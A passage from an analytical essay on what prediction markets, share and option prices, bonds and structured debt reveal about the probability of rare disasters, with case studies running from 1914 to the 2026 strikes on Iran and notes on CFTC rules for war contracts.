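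Switching from a market to a forecasting tournament may replace a bias toward low estimates of rare dangers with a bias toward high ones. Traders who overestimate these dangers lose money, and they can stake much of their savings on one mistaken belief. In a tournament, the same mistake is only one answer among many.

The essay makes a persuasive case against treating 3% as a measurement and using it to justify a burdensome law, but a weaker case against using forecasts to set priorities. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though they disagreed about the probability. A government dividing a budget has to judge which dangers are more likely, and it can at least examine the forecasters' written reasons. It would find it harder to justify restrictions to people who are burdened by them and reject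 the forecast.

### Polymarket's nuclear contract

A contract on a single nuclear explosion has a milder payment problem, because most of the world would probably survive. Polymarket listed such a contract in November 2025. The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market* reports that the contract had three deadlines: 31 March, 30 June and the end of 2026.

The contract attracted little interest until the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to figures cited by the news site Futurism, traders bet $10,000 on the Friday before the attacks and almost $244,000 on the following Tuesday. That day, Polymarket posted on X that the market price implied a 22% chance of a detonation by the end of the year. After widespread criticism, Polymarket deleted the post and archived the contract in March 2026, without explaining why.

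The 22% is hard to interpret and is no substitute for an estimate of the risk of nuclear war. Total trading came to about $847,000, but this counts every resale, so traders had less than that at stake. Buyers could also expect to collect after a single explosion in a distant country but perhaps not after a full nuclear war, so the price underweighted the worst outcomes.

Critics objected that the contract gave people a reason to want, or even cause, a nuclear explosion. Anyone able to set off a nuclear weapon would probably not do so for a share of $847,000. The incentive is more worrying when a few officials can influence the outcome, such as the date of an air strike. Polymarket's contract on when the US would next strike Iran stayed open and had drawn $56.4 million in bets.

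Better evidence supports the objection about insider trading. Futurism reports that in January 2026 an anonymous user won more than $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours before US troops abducted him. The next month, Israeli authorities arrested several citizens and military reservists and accused them of using classified information to bet on air strikes. Such trades can make a price more accurate, but they can also warn an enemy, and they let people profit from deaths they know are coming.

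Polymarket defended its other Middle East contracts as a source of answers for people affected by the attacks. Dustin Gouker, a prediction-market analyst quoted by The Daily Dot, thought the small benefit of knowing the probability of nuclear use did not justify letting people speculate on it. He also warned that a thinly traded market can produce false signals.

### US law on war and terrorism contracts

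Similar objections had stopped an American government project in 2003. The Policy Analysis Market, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded and Hanson helped design, would have let people trade on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Its website listed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as a sample event. Two senators denounced the project in July as a market in terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading began.

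US law now lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, block such contracts. Under the statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, the CFTC "may determine" that a contract is against the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. In 2011 the CFTC went further and prohibited contracts in all five categories.

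On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a replacement for its 2011 prohibition, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The new rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so the 2011 prohibition remains in force until at least February 2027. According to the investor newsletter *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), the new rule has no automatic ban, and the CFTC will instead decide whether a contract is against the public interest.

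The CFTC considers war and terrorism contracts "highly likely" to fail the test in its June proposal, according to *CFTC Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Prediction Markets* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. The CFTC would weigh national security, profit from harm to human life, and the temptation to trade on sensitive information.

The CFTC's proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), gives examples of which contracts would count as involving war. A contract on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz would, but one on how much oil passes through the strait would not. If a contract doesn't mention war but an act of war could settle it, the CFTC would treat it as a war contract unless its terms exclude that possibility.

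If the CFTC applies the final rule in the same way, a general contract on nuclear detonation or on human extinction from any cause would count as a war contract. So would near-miss contracts on conventional wars. Contracts on asteroids or reactor accidents could avoid this classification if their terms excluded deliberate attacks.

The rules don't cover Polymarket's international site, which Americans typically reach with software that hides their location. On US exchanges, people who want to bet on a war can still trade things whose prices a war would affect. The CFTC's example is a contract on whether Brent crude oil closes above $120 a barrel.

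## Do share and option prices contain a probability of disaster?

Shares lose value in most economic disasters, so their prices could reflect the fear of a war or a depression even where no one is allowed to trade contracts on such events. The first evidence is the equity premium, the gap between the average returns on shares and on government bills. Barro reports that in the G7 countries, over records that start between 1880 and 1934, shares returned an average of 7.1% a year after inflation and bills returned −0.1%, a gap of about 7 percentage points.

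Shares are riskier than bills, so investors should earn a premium for holding them. But in 1985 the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that ordinary risk explains almost none of the gap in returns. In Barro's version of their model, the premium equals γσ², where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth, a measure of how much growth varies. With γ at 4 and σ at 2%, the premium should be 4 × 0.02², or 0.16 points. A premium of 7 points would require a γ of 175. With that γ, a person whose consumption fell by 1% would value an extra dollar almost six times as much as before.

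### Payment for bearing disasters

Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors want the premium because shares might collapse in a disaster such as the Great Depression, just when people most need money. Most economists were not persuaded. Barro thinks they believed Rietz's argument needed disasters to be more frequent and severe than the historical record shows, and he counted twentieth-century disasters to check.

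Barro and Liao (2020), in *Rare Disaster Probability and Options Pricing*, write the part of the premium that comes from disasters as:

disaster premium = p × [E(1−b)^−γ − E(1−b)^(1−γ) − E(b)]

Here p is the yearly probability of a disaster, b is the fraction of consumption it destroys, and E means the average over disasters of different sizes. The model assumes that shares lose the same fraction b. The first term in the brackets is the value of a dollar during a disaster relative to its value in normal times. The second is the value, on the same scale, of what is left of each dollar invested in shares. The third is the average loss.

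If p is 1.7%, every disaster destroys 40% and γ is 4, the calculation is:

1.7% × (7.72 − 4.63 − 0.40) = 4.6 points a year

Shareholders lose an average of 0.7 percentage points a year to disasters (a 1.7% annual chance of a 40% loss). After that loss, they earn a premium of 4.6 points, which compensates them for losing money when a dollar is worth 7.7 times as much to them as usual.

The largest disasters account for most of the premium. The formula would give only 1.4 points if every disaster destroyed 29%, the average in Barro's count, but about 64 points if every disaster destroyed 64%. Barro therefore used the whole range of sizes. He also assumed that governments partly default on their bills in 40% of disasters, which makes bills less safe and the premium smaller. The table gives the total premium in his model, in points a year. Company debt raises the premium because lenders have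 first claim on what is left, so shareholders bear more of the loss.

| Assumptions | Companies without debt | Debt equal to half of equity |
|---|---|---|
| No disasters, γ = 4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| p = 1.7%, γ = 4 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| p = 1.7%, γ = 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| p = 2.5%, γ = 4 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

With a risk-aversion coefficient (γ) of 4, including disasters brings the model's equity premium close to the observed 7 percentage points. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011) used longer records, covering consumption in 28 countries and output in 40, and also matched the average premium with a reasonable degree of risk aversion.

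This fit does not prove that fear of disasters causes the premium. Lowering γ from 4 to 3, which is well within the usual range, removes more than half of the premium. Many combinations of assumptions fit equally well, and the premium alone can't show which is right. With company debt, Barro's model produces a premium of 7 points if p is 1.7% and γ is 4.3, or if p is 2.2% and γ is 4. If every disaster destroyed 25%, p would have to be 13.9%.

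Forecasters' estimates also fit the premium less well than the historical frequency of disasters does. Naebi (2026) used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey, to set the chances of a severe fall in output in several rare-disaster models. The models produced an average premium of about 3.3%, roughly half the historical American figure. Investors may fear disasters more than these forecasters do, or they may want payment for other risks as well.

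The blog post *The Market Prices Disasters as 1‑in‑8 (Even If History Says 1‑in‑60)*, about a working paper by the economist Gerrit Meyerheim, has a title that is easy to misread. The 1-in-8 is a risk-neutral probability of about 13% a year, while the real probability in Meyerheim's model is 1.7%.

The premium also has rival explanations. John Campbell and John Cochrane proposed in 1999 that people judge their consumption against its recent level, so even small drops hurt. Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron proposed in 2004 that investors fear lasting changes in economic growth. Seo and Wachter argue in *Option prices in a model with stochastic disaster risk* (2016) that both theories explain the average return on shares well, but neither can explain the price of put options without further assumptions.

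### What put options add

Traders often quote an option's price as an implied volatility, the amount the share index would have to vary in a year to justify that price under the Black–Scholes model, the standard formula for pricing options. A higher implied volatility means a more expensive option. Black–Scholes assumes that returns follow a bell curve, in which huge falls almost never happen. If that were true, implied volatility would be the same at every strike, the price at which the holder may sell.

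In practice, implied volatility is higher for low strikes. Seo and Wachter looked at three-month puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1996 to 2012. Implied volatility averaged 21% for strikes at the index's current level and 24% for strikes a few per cent below it. The index's actual volatility was only 16% a year. Buyers therefore paid more than its ordinary ups and downs would justify, with the largest markup on protection against bigger falls.

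Backus and colleagues asked whether option prices imply disasters as bad as those in the historical record. They built two models of consumption with the same average growth and overall variability. The first was based on history, with a 1% chance each year of a disaster that cut consumption by about 30% on average. The second was based on published estimates of the sudden falls implied by S&P 500 option prices, which they translated into falls in consumption by assuming a fixed link between consumption and share returns.

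| | Model from history | Model from option prices |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a fall of 3 standard deviations or more | 0.90% | 0.86% |
| Yearly chance of a fall of 5 standard deviations or more | 0.79% | 0.02% |
| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | 5.4 | 10.1 |

The models give similar probabilities for moderately bad years, but a fall of five standard deviations (growth about 17 points below normal) is about 40 times less likely in the option model. That model has small shocks more than once a year instead of rare collapses. It can produce the equity premium only with a risk-aversion coefficient of 10, twice the top of the range that Barro considers usual. Two other comparisons by Backus and colleagues, of option prices and of how much investors value money in bad times, also pointed to milder disasters.

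Seo and Wachter think the mistake is to assume that the probability of disaster is constant. Under that assumption, their model gives an implied volatility of 11% for a strike at the current index, far below the actual 21%, and 20% for the lower strikes. Share prices in this model hardly move except in a disaster, so a put that protects against small falls is worth little. Simple changes to the model don't fix the problem. For example, increasing γ from 3 to 4 raises the two figures to 17% and 27%, but the first is still too low and the second is now too high.

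Seo and Wachter then let the probability rise and fall around its average of about 3.6% a year. When it rises, investors pay less for shares, so a put can gain value even if no disaster happens. This raises the 11% to about 20% and makes the rest of the curve resemble real prices, using disasters as large as those in the historical record. The result is more convincing because they chose the model's settings to match share returns, not option prices.

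Seo and Wachter's result removes the conflict between options and history, but it doesn't show that investors expect disasters of historical size. When they replaced their range of disaster sizes with a very different one, the model's option prices barely changed. They present this as a strength, since the model doesn't depend on details that nobody can observe, but it also makes these options a poor guide to the size of the disaster investors fear. The strikes they compared are no more than 6% below the index, and puts at those strikes pay out in many ordinary downturns.

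### A disaster probability for each month

Barro and Liao used puts with strikes 10% to 50% below the index, which pay only after larger falls. They reasoned that ordinary fluctuations would almost never make such a put pay within six months, so its price should depend mainly on disasters. If disasters can strike at any time, doubling the time left on the put doubles the chance of one and should double the price. In the American data, doubling the time multiplied the price by 1.99. For a put with its strike at the current index, Black–Scholes predicts a factor of about 1.4.

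Barro and Liao mainly used a large dealer's month-end prices for puts with 30 to 180 days to expiry. These prices cover the S&P 500 from August 1994 to June 2018 and six foreign indices for shorter periods. For the United States, they added exchange data back to June 1983, though these are of poorer quality and mostly cover strikes about 10% below the index. They estimated one disaster probability for each month and index, and allowed for the chance of a sudden rise in fear before the put expired.

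| Period | Estimated US disaster probability, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| June 1983 to September 1987, average | 0.4% |
| October 1987 | 135% |
| October 1988 to July 1994, average | 2.9% |
| Gulf War, 1990–91 | 19–20% |
| August 1994 to June 2018, average | 7.0% |
| August 1998, Russian debt crisis | 29% |
| October and November 2008 | 42% |

An annual rate above 100% is possible because it lasts for much less than a year. If the rate of October 1987 had continued for a month, the chance of a disaster in that month would have been about 11%. Typically, about four-fifths of such a rise fades within a year.

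When Barro and Liao used only the dealer's data, their average estimate of the probability of disaster in the United States was 6.2%, higher than the 3% to 4% that earlier studies inferred from the frequency of past disasters. The United States had no disaster from 1994 to 2018. If the monthly estimates were right, the chance of that was only 22%, which is not low enough to refute them but gives some reason to suspect that they are too high.

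The 6.2% also depends on assuming that γ is 3. Option prices can be used to estimate only the probability multiplied by a number that depends on γ and the range of disaster sizes. For the same observed effect of the strike on prices, a γ of 2 would raise the estimate to about 8%, and a γ of 5 would lower it to about 4%. Changes in the estimate are more trustworthy than its level, but Barro and Liao calculate them by assuming that γ stays constant. If investors became more cautious in 2008, part of the rise to 42% reflects that caution rather than a higher chance of disaster.

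The estimates seem to contain some information about the economy. When the estimated probability rises, the worst plausible outcomes for growth get worse, while the best stay about the same. But this is mostly evidence about recessions, since the American data contain no disaster. The estimates move almost exactly with the VIX, a widely published index of expected share-price swings, with a correlation of 0.96 (1 would be perfect). They are less closely tied to political worry. In early 2017 the estimate was around 1%, while a newspaper-based index of policy uncertainty was far above its average.

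### Is crash protection too expensive?

Many investors believe that people overpay for far-out-of-the-money puts. Antti Ilmanen, an investment manager, argued in 2012 that selling insurance against financial losses had paid well over the long run and that buying it had paid badly. Research by Tim Bollerslev and Viktor Todorov is consistent with investors being paid a lot to bear crash risk. They compared option prices from 1996 to 2008 with sudden moves in S&P 500 futures, measured every five minutes from 1990 to 2008. Compensation for rare events accounted for about 5 percentage points of the yearly equity premium, according to a summary of their results by CXO Advisory, an investment research site.

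Other methods give a much smaller figure. *A Tale of Two Tails* (de Vries, 2021) compared the distribution of S&P 500 returns with the distribution implied by option prices, without assuming a particular model of disasters. The worst 5% of returns accounted for 17% of the equity premium, or about 1.2 percentage points if the premium is 7%. The two studies define bad events differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the gap is too wide to treat either figure as settled.

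Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, replied to Ilmanen that past returns can't show that such options are overpriced, because a few enormous moves determine what they pay. If the index starts at 100, a put with a strike of 90 pays 5 after a 15% fall, 20 after a 30% fall and 50 after a 60% fall. Even decades of returns could therefore badly understate the average payout if they include several 15% falls but no 60% fall.

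The crash of October 1987 gives Taleb's argument some support. Barro and Liao's estimate of the probability of disaster averaged only 0.4% in the four years before the S&P 500 fell by 20.5% in one day. An investor who judged puts by their recent payouts would have thought them poor value, sold them and missed the payout from the crash. Option prices since then have implied a much higher probability, so protection may have been too cheap before 1987 and too expensive afterwards, though one crash is not enough to establish either.

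Even reliable evidence that buyers of puts lose money would not settle the dispute, because a fair price for a put includes a risk premium. Barro and Liao calculate this premium using a γ of 3.5 and a typical range of disaster sizes. A fair price is about 5 times the average payout for a strike 10% below the index, 12 times for a strike 30% below and 40 times for a strike 50% below. Buyers of puts with a strike 50% below would lose almost 98% of their money on average, more than Kalshi's longshot buyers lose, even though the price was fair.

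Ilmanen is probably right that buyers of crash protection have usually lost money. But to conclude that they paid too much, we would also need to know how likely the worst falls are and how much investors would need the money then. There are almost no past cases by which to judge the cheapest puts, which protect against falls of half or more.

### Share-price falls are not the same as disasters

A put pays when share prices fall, which can happen without an economic disaster. The crash of 1987 made many puts extremely valuable, but no depression followed. Disasters can also leave shareholders unharmed, and in such cases put prices are a poor measure of the danger to people. During the Spanish Civil War, output per person in neighbouring Portugal fell by 15% between 1934 and 1936, but Portuguese shares gained 13.4% a year after inflation, according to Barro's figures. Norway's output per person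 fell by 20% in the Second World War, but its share prices rose slightly faster than consumer prices.

Option prices also cover a short period. Barro and Liao's main estimates use options that expire within six months. A catastrophe that investors expect in ten years would affect the prices of those options only if alarm might spread, or the first damage might appear, before the options expire. Share prices depend on profits much further ahead, but they also respond to interest rates, expected growth and investors' caution, so the effect of one distant danger is hard to detect.

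These prices also don't identify the danger, because a put pays out whatever causes the fall. Barro and Liao's estimates for different countries usually rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.89, which suggests that investors mostly fear a disaster that would hit all of the countries. To identify that disaster, an observer has to check what was in the news when the estimates rose, or look at assets that a particular disaster would hit hardest, such as airline shares in a pandemic.

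## Did markets see past wars, crashes and pandemics coming?

Markets may have priced a catastrophe correctly even if it surprised almost everyone. If traders correctly give each of 50 dangers a 2% chance, one of them will happen on average, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens will have cost about 2 cents the day before. Anyone who studies only that contract will wrongly conclude that traders overlooked the danger.

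A fairer test is whether prices implied a clearly higher chance of disaster than usual while people still had time to act, without doing the same in many quiet months. Suppose disasters begin in 10 months out of 1,000, and put option prices jump before 8 of them. If prices also jump before 10% of the 990 quiet months, there are 99 false alarms. Someone who bought protection after every jump would have been right 8 times out of 107.

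Researchers have mostly studied disasters that happened, rather than dangers that came to nothing. This can make investors look complacent even if they priced the risk reasonably, and can make warnings look more reliable than they were because the false alarms are left out.

### COVID-19, January to March 2020

The table compares the outbreak with the S&P 500 and the VIX, an index of expected share-price swings. Most of the figures come from *What do Index Options Teach us About Covid-19?* (Jackwerth, 2020) and *Volatility Markets Underreacted to the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cheng, 2020).

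| Date in 2020 | State of the outbreak | S&P 500 | VIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Hospitals around Wuhan are treating a pneumonia of unknown cause | 3,258 | 12 |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan; the US has confirmed its first case | 3,326 | 13 |
| 19 February | More than 2,000 people have died, nearly all in China | 3,386 | 14 |
| 28 February | Outbreaks are growing in Italy, Iran and South Korea | 2,954 | 40 |
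| 2 March | The US has reported its first death | 3,090 | 33 |
| 12 March | The World Health Organization declared a pandemic the day before | 2,481 | 75 |
| 16 March | 7,180 people have died worldwide | 2,386 | 83 |
| 23 March | Much of the world is under lockdown | 2,237 | 62 |

American shares rose by almost 2% in the four weeks after the Wuhan lockdown and reached a record high on 19 February. They then lost 34% in less than five weeks.

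The market could have reached a record high even if investors were worried about the virus. If they saw a 10% chance of a 34% fall, their expected loss was only 3.4%, which good news about profits could have offset. Put options are a better test because most of their value comes from the possible fall. Jackwerth used option prices to estimate the range of values that investors thought possible for the S&P 500 in June. On 20 February, the range had much the same shape as on 2 January. It reflected some concern by 28 February and the full impact only on 16 March.

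Option prices in other countries reacted no sooner. *COVID-19 and market expectations* (Hanke, Kosolapova and Weissensteiner, 2020) studied share-index options in the United States, Japan, Britain, Germany, France and Italy, and found no sign that traders expected major economic damage until late February. It calls the first reaction "late, abrupt and simultaneous". Italy had a serious outbreak by then and the United States had not reported a death, yet option prices in both countries moved together. Traders were probably reacting to the news that the virus had spread beyond China rather than to the danger in each country. Prices in the six countries diverged only from mid-March.

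By 16 March, option prices implied a 42% chance of a crash scenario, with the S&P 500 at around 1,505 in December, and a 58% chance of a recovery to around 2,966. These are risk-neutral probabilities, which exaggerate bad outcomes. When Jackwerth removed the risk premium, assuming a risk-aversion coefficient of 3, the crash scenario became an extremely uncertain one centred on 2,824, with a 38% probability, and the average forecast for December was 3,009. The index passed its February high in August and stood at about 3,700 in mid-December. This recovery doesn't show that the fear in March was excessive, because it followed enormous interventions by governments and central banks that might have failed.

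Cheng tested a different market, VIX futures. A VIX futures contract fixes a price today for the value of the VIX on a later date, so its buyer gains if the VIX ends above that price. On 2 March, with the VIX at 33, futures that settled on 18 March cost 26. Cheng's forecast for that date, from a formula that used only past values of the VIX, was just over 30. Because of the risk premium, futures should normally cost more than such a forecast. The same futures cost 58 on 12 March, against a forecast of 65, and settled at 70. Cheng calculates that a trader who bought the April contract at the end of February and held it through March would have doubled her money.

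On 21 February, futures still cost more than the forecast, and they became too cheap only once share prices were falling, so the gap does not show that traders missed the pandemic in January. If traders made a mistake, it was to expect the turmoil to fade quickly. Futures had also been too cheap during the financial crisis. When the VIX reached 70 on 10 October 2008, November futures cost only 38, about 20 points below the forecast. Cheng also found that the gap had helped to predict futures returns in the years before 2020, so COVID-19 was not a fluke. But Cheng leaves open whether traders were wrong. If they expected governments to rescue the economy, insurance against further turmoil was worth less to them.

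### Who moved before the fall?

Some researchers have found earlier signs in prices for particular sectors. In *Pandemic tail risk* (2024), Breugem, Corvino and colleagues divided the American share market into nine sectors and ranked them by how much of their work people could do from home. They measured how much more investors paid for protection against large falls than against small ones. For the whole S&P 500, this measure rose only from 0.157 to 0.167 before 19 February, and later reached 0.54. For the three sectors least suited to home working, it began to climb at the start of February.

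The statistical tests give weaker support than the charts for the claim that traders identified the vulnerable sectors before any Western lockdown. The result is not significant when Breugem and colleagues compare the 30 days on either side of 19 February, the comparison closest to the event. It is significant over 60 days or more, but those tests compare the months before the crash with the months after it. By their averages, the measure later rose by about 0.04 in the least suited sectors and 0.10 in the others. That difference alone could produce much of the result without any early warning. The three sectors then fell about as much as the whole market.

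Trades by company insiders provide better evidence. *Insider Trading and Geographic Proximity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) summarises research by Erin Henry, George Plesko and Caleb Rawson, who compared directors and executives at American companies with and without production or suppliers in China. Before the pandemic, both groups sold their own companies' shares after similar price rises. In early 2020, insiders at companies with links to China sold sooner, while the others tended to sell after their shares had started to fall. The early sellers made about 3% more on their sales and avoided roughly $300 million in losses. Executives accounted for most of the difference, although their trades attract more legal scrutiny than directors' trades.

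Henry and colleagues do not think these insiders had secret information. The American press had covered the Wuhan lockdown, and companies had mentioned it in their financial reports. Insiders whose factories had closed probably understood this news better than other investors did. Insiders' total share sales also helped predict the market early in the pandemic, so their knowledge was slow to reach prices even though they must report their trades publicly.

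Jackwerth also reports that "firms", meaning members of the clearing house that guarantees option trades rather than ordinary companies, bought crash protection in time. They bought it in the four weeks to 16 March, and shares were already falling for most of that period. Jackwerth found no clear pattern in the four weeks to 20 February. Retail customers bought protection a month later than the firms, as the market recovered.

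Investors were therefore slow to react to the available information, but no slower than governments. The S&P 500 had lost 13% of its value by 28 February, two weeks before the United States declared a national emergency. An official who treated that fall as a warning would have gained useful time.

### London bonds before August 1914

The historian Niall Ferguson argues in *Earning from History?* (2008) that the First World War took investors by surprise, although many historians describe it as the result of decades of rising tension. Gavrilo Princip killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. The first English-language report Ferguson could find that linked the resulting crisis to a financial risk appeared on page 19 of The Times on 22 July.

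Bond yields, which rise when bond prices fall, followed a similar pattern. The yield on British government bonds was 3.33% two days before the assassination and still 3.33% on 24 July, the day after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia. It reached 3.55% on 31 July. Austrian yields rose earlier, from 4.65% on 10 July to 4.94% a week later. Elsewhere, Ferguson found no significant change in bonds, short-term lending or currencies until the last week before the war.

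Vienna's stock exchange closed on 27 July 1914, the other continental exchanges had closed by 30 July, and London and New York closed on 31 July. London did not reopen until January 1915. An investor who had correctly feared war but waited for more evidence could no longer sell on these exchanges.

The calm bond yields of June 1914 rule out less than Ferguson suggests. British government bonds had lost 9.3% of their value by the end of the year. If investors in June had put the chance of a war with that effect at 5%, bond prices would have been only about 0.5% lower and yields less than 0.02 percentage points higher. Yields ordinarily moved by as much as 0.05 points in a week that month. It is therefore impossible to tell from these prices whether investors thought war was impossible or gave it a 5% chance, though a 50% chance would have been hard to miss.

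Investors may also have learned to ignore political crises, since each one that ended peacefully gave them a reason not to sell during the next. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, found that political events seemed to affect London bonds much less from 1881 to 1914 than from 1843 to 1880. Crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the decade before the First World War had little effect on bond prices.

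Investors behaved differently in the 1930s. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds followed in 1935. The Economist wrote in October 1938 that almost everyone in the City of London had thought war likely in the preceding weeks. Ferguson thinks investors had learned from 1914, although the Depression and government defaults also pushed down foreign bonds.

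Investors who expected the Second World War did not know which assets to buy. Before it began, many moved money from Britain to the United States, where assets had done better in the First World War, but British assets earned more in the Second. Ferguson also suggests that a world war stops influencing investors after about 25 years. The economist Hélène Rey objected in a published comment that his history contains only four cases, with no common pattern.

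One of the four, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, ended without a war. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell 1.85% on the day President Kennedy announced the crisis, before he spoke, and about 2% the next day. Investors may have thought nuclear war was unlikely, which the outcome seems to confirm. But they may also have seen no point in selling, because after a full nuclear war their cash would have been as useless as their shares.

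### The Iraq war of 2003

A war that governments discuss openly for months is easier to price. Before the American invasion of Iraq, the exchange Tradesports offered a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein was no longer the country's leader by the end of June 2003. The economists Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz used it to measure the expected cost of the war and circulated their results before the invasion.

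Daily price changes showed that when the contract's implied chance of war rose by 10 percentage points, the S&P 500 fell by about 1.5% and oil rose by about $1 a barrel. Extending that relationship from no chance of war to certainty implies that war would lower American share prices by about 15%. Share option prices suggested that this 15% was an average that included a small chance of a much larger fall.

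The invasion began on 20 March. If traders had put the chance of war at 70%, the rise to 100% should have lowered share prices by another 4.5%. Instead, the S&P 500 rose by about 12% between 11 and 21 March. Wolfers and Zitzewitz later concluded that the war's immediate effects were better than investors had feared, and the sectors most sensitive to war news recovered. Traders had foreseen the war but seem to have overestimated how much it would hurt share prices, at least in the short run. The rebound does not prove that their fear was irrational, because even a small chance of a disastrous war would have lowered prices beforehand, and prices would then have risen once the early fighting went well.

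The contract was an imperfect measure of the chance of war, since Saddam could have gone into exile without an invasion or held on past June despite one. But unlike the bond prices of 1914, it let the three economists separate the chance of war from its expected effect. A fall in share prices alone could mean that investors thought war more likely or that they expected it to be worse.

### Highly rated debt before 2008

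The dispute over the 2008 crisis is about what investors should have earned for risks they took years earlier. In the preceding boom, banks combined many loans or bonds into pools and sold claims on the repayments in slices. Owners of the junior slices took the first losses, and owners of the senior slices lost money only after the junior slices were wiped out. Credit-rating agencies gave many senior slices their highest grades.

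Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of being lost completely, and the junior owners absorb the first 15 losses. If the loans fail independently, the senior owners have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of losing money. But if a slump raises each loan's chance of failure to 25%, that chance rises to about 99%. The senior owners' investment looks very safe on average, but almost all of its losses come in slumps.

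Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) argue in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* that many investors looked only at average losses. Because of the risk premium, a bond that fails only in slumps should pay more than one that fails equally often for unrelated reasons. Suppose each has a 1% yearly chance of total loss and a dollar is worth three times as much in a slump. The first bond should then pay about 3 percentage points more than a safe bond, and the second about 1 point more. A rating based on average losses would be the same for both, so an investor who relied on it would accept 1 point for either.

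Coval and colleagues use the term "economic catastrophe bonds" for bonds that fail only in slumps. They found that many of these structured investments paid far less than alternatives that also lose heavily in slumps, such as selling put options on the S&P 500. If they are right, investors in senior debt had sold insurance against an economic disaster too cheaply, possibly without realising they had sold any.

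Pierre Collin-Dufresne, Robert Goldstein and Fan Yang disputed this in 2012, arguing that Coval and colleagues' model understated the risk of companies failing suddenly for reasons of their own. If total expected losses stay the same but more of them come from isolated failures, the junior owners bear more of the losses and the senior owners bear less. Senior debt is then safer in a slump than Coval and colleagues calculated, and its low return is easier to justify. After making this change and matching the model to the cost of insuring companies' debts over both short and long periods, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues could explain the pre-crisis prices of all the slices.

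The reply weakens the claim that senior debt was cheap insurance compared with options, but both markets could still have underestimated the probability of a slump. Once the crisis began, the revised model fitted senior prices only if it included a possible catastrophic fall in the whole market. Investors may have given that possibility too little weight earlier, or the danger itself may have increased. Both sides studied slices of ordinary corporate debt, so neither result shows whether investors misjudged the mortgage debt at the centre of the crisis.

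Other evidence suggests that few people saw how severe the crisis would be. The Dow Jones peaked on 9 October 2007, two months after mortgage losses began to disrupt lending between banks. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, earlier research found that even insiders at financial companies did not sell their shares in time. Barro and Liao's option-based estimate of the chance of disaster reached 42% only after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Low prices for crash protection during the crisis are harder to interpret, because traders may have expected governments to rescue the banks.

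### Bets before the 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The United States had spent weeks threatening to strike and moving forces into the region, so people following the news had good reason to think an attack was possible, but much less reason to expect it on that day.

Bubblemaps, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, identified six Polymarket accounts that together made roughly $1 million by betting that the United States would strike Iran by 28 February. The accounts were new and had bet only on the timing of an attack. Some bought shares at about 10 cents each, hours before the first explosions in Tehran.

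A leaked decision is a more likely explanation than luck for the six accounts' winnings, because the accounts were new and placed large bets on a single question so close to the attack. The Israeli arrests over earlier bets on air strikes also make a leak more plausible. The trading pattern alone can't prove it, though. Winning at 10 cents is not suspicious by itself, since many accounts bet on other dates and lost, and nobody investigates them. The six accounts may also belong to one person, who would have needed only one lucky guess.

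The low price is also evidence that the public didn't foresee the attack, because nobody could have bought the contract for 10 cents if ordinary traders had expected an attack that day. Prices of contracts with later deadlines better reflect what the public could foresee, since troop movements can make a war more likely without revealing its date. A leak should mainly raise the price of the contract with the earliest deadline after the planned attack.

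### What helped investors anticipate an event

The table compares what investors could observe with when they reacted.

| Event | Information available beforehand | Earlier examples | Main reaction in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | Mostly secret diplomacy | No war on that scale for a century | The final week |
| Second World War | Hitler's open breaches of treaties | First World War | Years before, in bonds of exposed countries |
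| Iraq war, 2003 | Public threats and troop movements | Gulf War of 1991 | Months before |
| 2008 crisis | Visible mortgage losses, but unclear links between banks | No comparable American crisis since the 1930s | Mostly after large losses had appeared |
| COVID-19 | Published case counts and lockdowns | Recent epidemics with little effect on shares | About a month after the Wuhan lockdown |
| Iran strikes, 2026 | Public build-up, secret date | American and Israeli strikes in 2025 | Some bets on the exact day came hours before |

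Investors anticipated catastrophes best when governments had announced what they might do and there was a recent war to compare with. Public information alone was not enough. In January 2020 anyone could read about the Wuhan lockdown, but investors also had to work out how far the virus would spread and how governments would respond.

Earlier examples can make such judgments worse. Jackwerth found that SARS in 2003 and H1N1 flu in 2009 had no visible effect on the S&P 500 or its options, and that Ebola in 2014 may have caused a mild reaction. An investor who learned from those outbreaks would reasonably have expected COVID-19 to pass too, but all three were at the mild end of the range.

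Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. The Iraq war had both public information and a recent example, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Even when prices react before most of the damage, the warning can be short. In 2020 a government that watched share prices would have had about two extra weeks, enough to order masks or cancel large events but not to build a factory.

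## What do insurers and catastrophe bonds charge for rare disasters?

Insurance prices are easier to compare with the real risk than share or option prices, because an insurance contract specifies the disaster and modelling firms estimate how much it will cost on average. Buyers of catastrophe cover commonly pay two to three times that estimate.

### A catastrophe bond from issue to payout

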